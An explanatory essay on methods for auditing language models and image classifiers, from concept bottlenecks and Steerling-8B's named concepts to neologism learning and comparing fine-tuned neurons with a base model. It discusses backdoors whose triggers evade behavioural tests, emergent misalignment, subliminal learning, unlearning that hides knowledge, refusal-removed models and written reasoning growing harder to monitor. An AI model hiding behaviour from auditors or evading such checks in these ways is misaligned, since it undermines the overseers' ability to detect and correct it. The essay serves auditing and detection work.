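Concept bottleneck models are built to make predictions from concepts that people have named. One network scores a picture for each concept on a list, such as "black wings" or "medium-sized", and a second network uses those scores to predict a label, such as the species of bird. The training pictures are marked with both the concepts and the correct label. People can also correct the scores. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who sees bone spurs on an X-ray and sets that concept to "present", and the model then uses the corrected score in its prediction.

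A concept's score can carry information that its name doesn't cover, which researchers call leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example in which a model that has to recognise men encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young".

Suppose, for example, that 1,000 photographs all show young people. Half are men whose shirts carry the team's name, and half are women whose shirts don't. The first network scores every man 0.99 for "young" and every woman 0.91. A person reading the scores would see 1,000 correct answers, but a second network could tell the men from the women every time just by checking whether each score is above 0.95.

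Information theory makes this exact. The mutual information I(A; B) is how much knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B. A score leaks information about the label when

I(score; label) > I(true concept; label).

In the made-up case, the right-hand side is zero because everyone is young, while the left-hand side is one bit. A score can leak information about another concept in the same way.

Leakage is easy to miss because it doesn't make the model less accurate. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 partly prevents it, and *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes models that do this. A network with rounded scores can pass on hidden information only by getting some of the concepts wrong, which people can check. Other designs give each concept a list of numbers instead of a single score, which leaves more room for leakage.

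A low leakage score can be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) measures leakage in four designs as how much more their concept predictions reveal about the label than the true concepts do. The ordinary bottleneck scored 0.052, and two designs with richer concepts scored 0.098 and 0.108. The fourth scored only 0.002 because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts.

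Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, and a model whose list lacks "scales" will recognise reptiles poorly unless it gets information about scales some other way. On a collection of bird photographs, bottlenecks that limited leakage lost more performance when they had fewer concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore calls leakage benign if the model stays accurate and correcting its concepts still improves its predictions.

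This standard seems reasonable for the radiologist, who wants a tool that responds sensibly to corrections, but it is too weak for an auditor. The leaked information is the unnamed part of the model's reasoning, and a good response to corrected concepts does not reveal what else that part can do.

### A language model built on 33,732 concepts

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, applied the same idea to Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from Guide Labs. They first needed a list of concepts broad enough to cover a language model's training text, and none existed. They had a language model attach short tags to 44 million passages, which produced about 14 million different tags. A program then sorted the tags into 80,000 clusters, discarded incoherent clusters and merged near-duplicates, leaving 33,732 concepts, each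 with a name and a short description. A smaller model used these concepts to label the rest of the training text.

In Steerling, the concepts sit between the main network and the final step that scores each possible token:

score of a token = sum over concepts of each concept's contribution + residual

The residual is whatever bypasses the concepts. Suppose the score for "goal" is 6, with 3 from football, 2 from sport in general and 1 from the residual. Suppressing the football concept would lower the score by 3, because the contributions add up.

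Steerling's design measures how much its concepts omit for every output, which an ordinary list of concepts cannot do. Madsen and colleagues also trained models with different amounts of computing power, the largest about 1,000 times the smallest. As computing power increased, more of the prediction went through the concepts and less through the residual. The loss in capability was modest, with Steerling's average benchmark results within about 10% of those of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

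But a small residual is not enough to show that the names cover the model's behaviour. Training penalises the residual, so information that fits no concept has to disappear or move into the concepts, where it becomes leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also carries hidden information about gender. The calculated effect of suppressing that concept would be correct, but its name would be incomplete. They add losses that tie each concept to its labels, which should reduce leakage but cannot rule it out. An auditor would need to measure both the residual and the leakage, since reducing one can increase the other.

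The labels are also imperfect. A language model rated how relevant the assigned concepts were to new passages on a scale from 1 to 5. The assigned concepts averaged 2.94, compared with 3.50 for concepts derived from the original tags.

Madsen and colleagues tested whether people recognise the concepts. They took 100 concepts and, for each one, listed the words that appear unusually often in passages labelled with it. Nine people saw only these lists, suggested names and rated how clearly the words formed a single concept. They rated the concept as recognisable in 55% of 303 responses, borderline in 27% and incoherent in 17%. In a second round, eight people compared possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where the names came from. The automatic names did about as well as human-written names, or better, and far better than the names of neighbouring concepts.

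This is a stricter test than asking people to approve a plausible label, but it checks the concepts in the text, not the model's internal variables for them. The word lists came from labelled passages, so "sports" could pass easily even if Steerling's variable for it also carried information about gender.

The list also reflects what people write about more than what auditors look for. Science accounts for 38% of the concepts, and only about eight labels were added for their relevance to alignment, although some of the general concepts may be useful there too. The concepts come just before the final step, so they show what raised a token's score but not why the earlier layers activated them. An unnamed feature in an early layer could still determine when a named concept becomes active. Madsen and colleagues accept this limit and do not claim to explain every neuron.

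### Inventing words for what the model has learned

People could extend their own vocabulary instead of restricting the model to existing concepts. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argued in 2025 that models categorize the world differently from people, so describing a model's concept with the nearest English word loses the difference. They proposed coining new words that are general enough to use in many situations but specific enough to convey something precise. It is encouraging that chess grandmasters were able to learn concepts from AlphaZero.

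Hewitt, Geirhos, Kim and Oyvind Tafjord then developed a technique called neologism learning, which *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* summarises. It has three steps:

1. Add a new word to the model's vocabulary and freeze everything else. Adjust only the list of numbers that represents the new word, until prompts that use it produce answers like those in a set of examples.
2. Ask the model what the word means.
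3. Put the model's description into the prompt in place of the new word, and check whether the answers stay the same.

In the last step, called plug-in evaluation, researchers judge the model's description by its effects, so they don't have to trust what the model says about itself.

In an early experiment, the team trained a new word on answers that were a single terse sentence, then asked Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, for synonyms. One suggestion was "lack", which looked like a failure until the team asked for a tiramisu recipe and "a lack answer", and Gemma replied with little more than three ingredients and an instruction to repeat. Asking in plain English for a single-sentence answer didn't produce the same terse tone. "Lack" also worked to some extent on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model.

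"Lack" describes the new word better than "single-sentence" does, judged by its effects, but an auditor who read "lack" in a report would learn almost nothing. A description can pass the plug-in test and still mean little to people, in which case it doesn't serve the purpose Hewitt and colleagues had for new words. People could perhaps learn such a word from examples of its use, but they would understand it in a different way than if they had read a definition.

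Some descriptions sound informative but may be wrong. In one case, Gemma was trained on incorrect answers and described them as often having truncated sentences, missing words or random characters, though an incorrect answer needn't have any of these. The plug-in test can catch such errors only if researchers measure the right effect. In the tiramisu experiment they measured answer length, but two words could have the same effect on length and very different effects on honesty, for example.

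The need for examples is a more serious limit for auditing. Someone has to collect answers that show a feature before anyone can train a word for it, and an auditor who has never noticed the feature won't have those answers. Hewitt and his co-workers also don't yet know under what conditions models can describe what they have learned.

### Looking for change before meaning

An auditor who has two versions of a model can start by looking for differences between them. Shone and Dunlap compare each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the model before fine-tuning. If a neuron's average activation rises from 0.1 to 2 while its output vector stays the same, its average contribution becomes 20 times as large. An auditor can flag that neuron without knowing what it does, then read the passages that activate it.

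Shone and Dunlap tried this on models that researchers had deliberately given three kinds of flaw. Some had backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. Others had emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow bad behaviour makes a model behave maliciously in unrelated conversations. The rest had traits acquired through subliminal learning. The comparison helped find the neurons behind the trained behaviours, and they used it to build auditing methods that look for hidden behaviour directly in the models' weights. They also found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in the original training, so auditors may already have a usable description of a flagged neuron from the base model.

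Their study of "unlearning" shows what such a comparison can add to ordinary tests. Unlearning methods train a model to forget dangerous knowledge, in this case about cybersecurity. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, in some cases through mechanisms resembling backdoors. Ordinary tests can miss this because the model answers fewer questions correctly in either case.

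Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI used a similar strategy with sparse autoencoders in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, which studies how emergent misalignment arises under many training conditions. As OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* explains, they first picked the dictionary entries whose activations rose most after fine-tuning on bad advice, then asked what those entries meant. The entries could be named in ordinary human terms. Several related to misaligned personas, and experiments linked these causally to the malicious answers. This method can only rank entries already in the dictionary, so it would miss changes that the dictionary doesn't capture.

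Comparing neurons avoids that problem, but a behaviour that the base model already had will not show up as a difference. A change can also be spread over so many neurons that none stands out, as with the 100 weak numbers in the worked example about image classifiers.

Comparing a model with its original also reveals harmless changes. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) points to more than 9,000 publicly available models with "abliterated" in their names, which means that someone has removed their tendency to refuse requests. If that person also added a backdoor, the comparison would show both changes, and the auditor would have to separate them.

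Harabor and colleagues also tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by adding vectors to their activations. A vector built from six general questions that Anthropic had used to detect such models worked no better than random ones. A vector built from the trigger itself worked better, but someone who has just downloaded a model doesn't know the trigger, so they may be able to locate a change without being able to undo it.

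### Checks on data and behaviour

Controls on where training data come from do not require names for a model's internal features. Subliminal learning mostly requires the teacher and student to start from the same model, so a developer who records which model wrote each dataset can flag risky pairs of teacher and student without understanding the numbers in the data. Such records would also help against Nakkiran's altered pictures, which look normal and carry correct labels. Records alone would not stop biases from passing between unrelated models, as happened in Draganov and colleagues' experiments, but they would show which teacher to examine.

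Without records, searching the data by similarity is a poor substitute. Steerling can retrieve the training passages whose representations are most similar to that of a given output, but Madsen and colleagues say that this measures similarity, not influence. If a student model got its preference for owls from lists of numbers, the search would probably return passages about owls and rank the number lists far below them.

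Behavioural tests also need no account of what happens inside a model, but testers have to know what to try. If a backdoor's trigger is a particular pair of tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10 billion possible pairs, and trying them all at 1,000 tests a second would take 116 days. With three tokens it would take about 32,000 years. Knowing roughly what to look for makes the search much easier. Anyone testing names would easily notice the rule that made a model answer in French when it saw a woman's name, but someone testing arithmetic would almost never find it.

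Testers can often learn more by reading a model's written reasoning, but this may be getting less reliable. Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Audits depend more on examining a model's internals when the model writes down less of its reasoning.

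### What an auditor needs to have

In practice, the choice between these methods depends largely on what the auditor can get hold of.

| Method | What it requires | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Retraining, and a definition of changes that should not matter | Visible patterns that people would not use |
| Named concepts | Retraining on text labelled with concepts | Leaked information and the causes of a concept's activity |
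| New words | Examples of the feature | Features that nobody has noticed |
| Comparison with a base model | The parameters of both versions | Whatever both share, and changes spread thinly |
| Records of data origin | Trustworthy records | Problems in data from trusted sources |
| Tests of behaviour | An idea of what to test | Triggers that nobody tries |

Only a developer can realistically retrain a large model, so outside auditors mostly have to choose from the last four rows. They can also combine these methods. An auditor can compare the model with its base model to find neurons that have changed, then collect passages that activate those neurons. The auditor can train a new word on these passages, ask the model to describe the word, and run the plug-in test. The description can then help the auditor decide which behaviours to test.

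This chain could fail on the random mapping that Dubiński and colleagues taught a student. The comparison might reveal changed neurons, but ordinary passages contain few lists of four numbers, so the auditor might never find examples from which to train a word. The auditor would still know that training had changed something nobody could explain. The developer could then retrain the earlier version without the teacher's texts, and would not need a name for what the student had learned.
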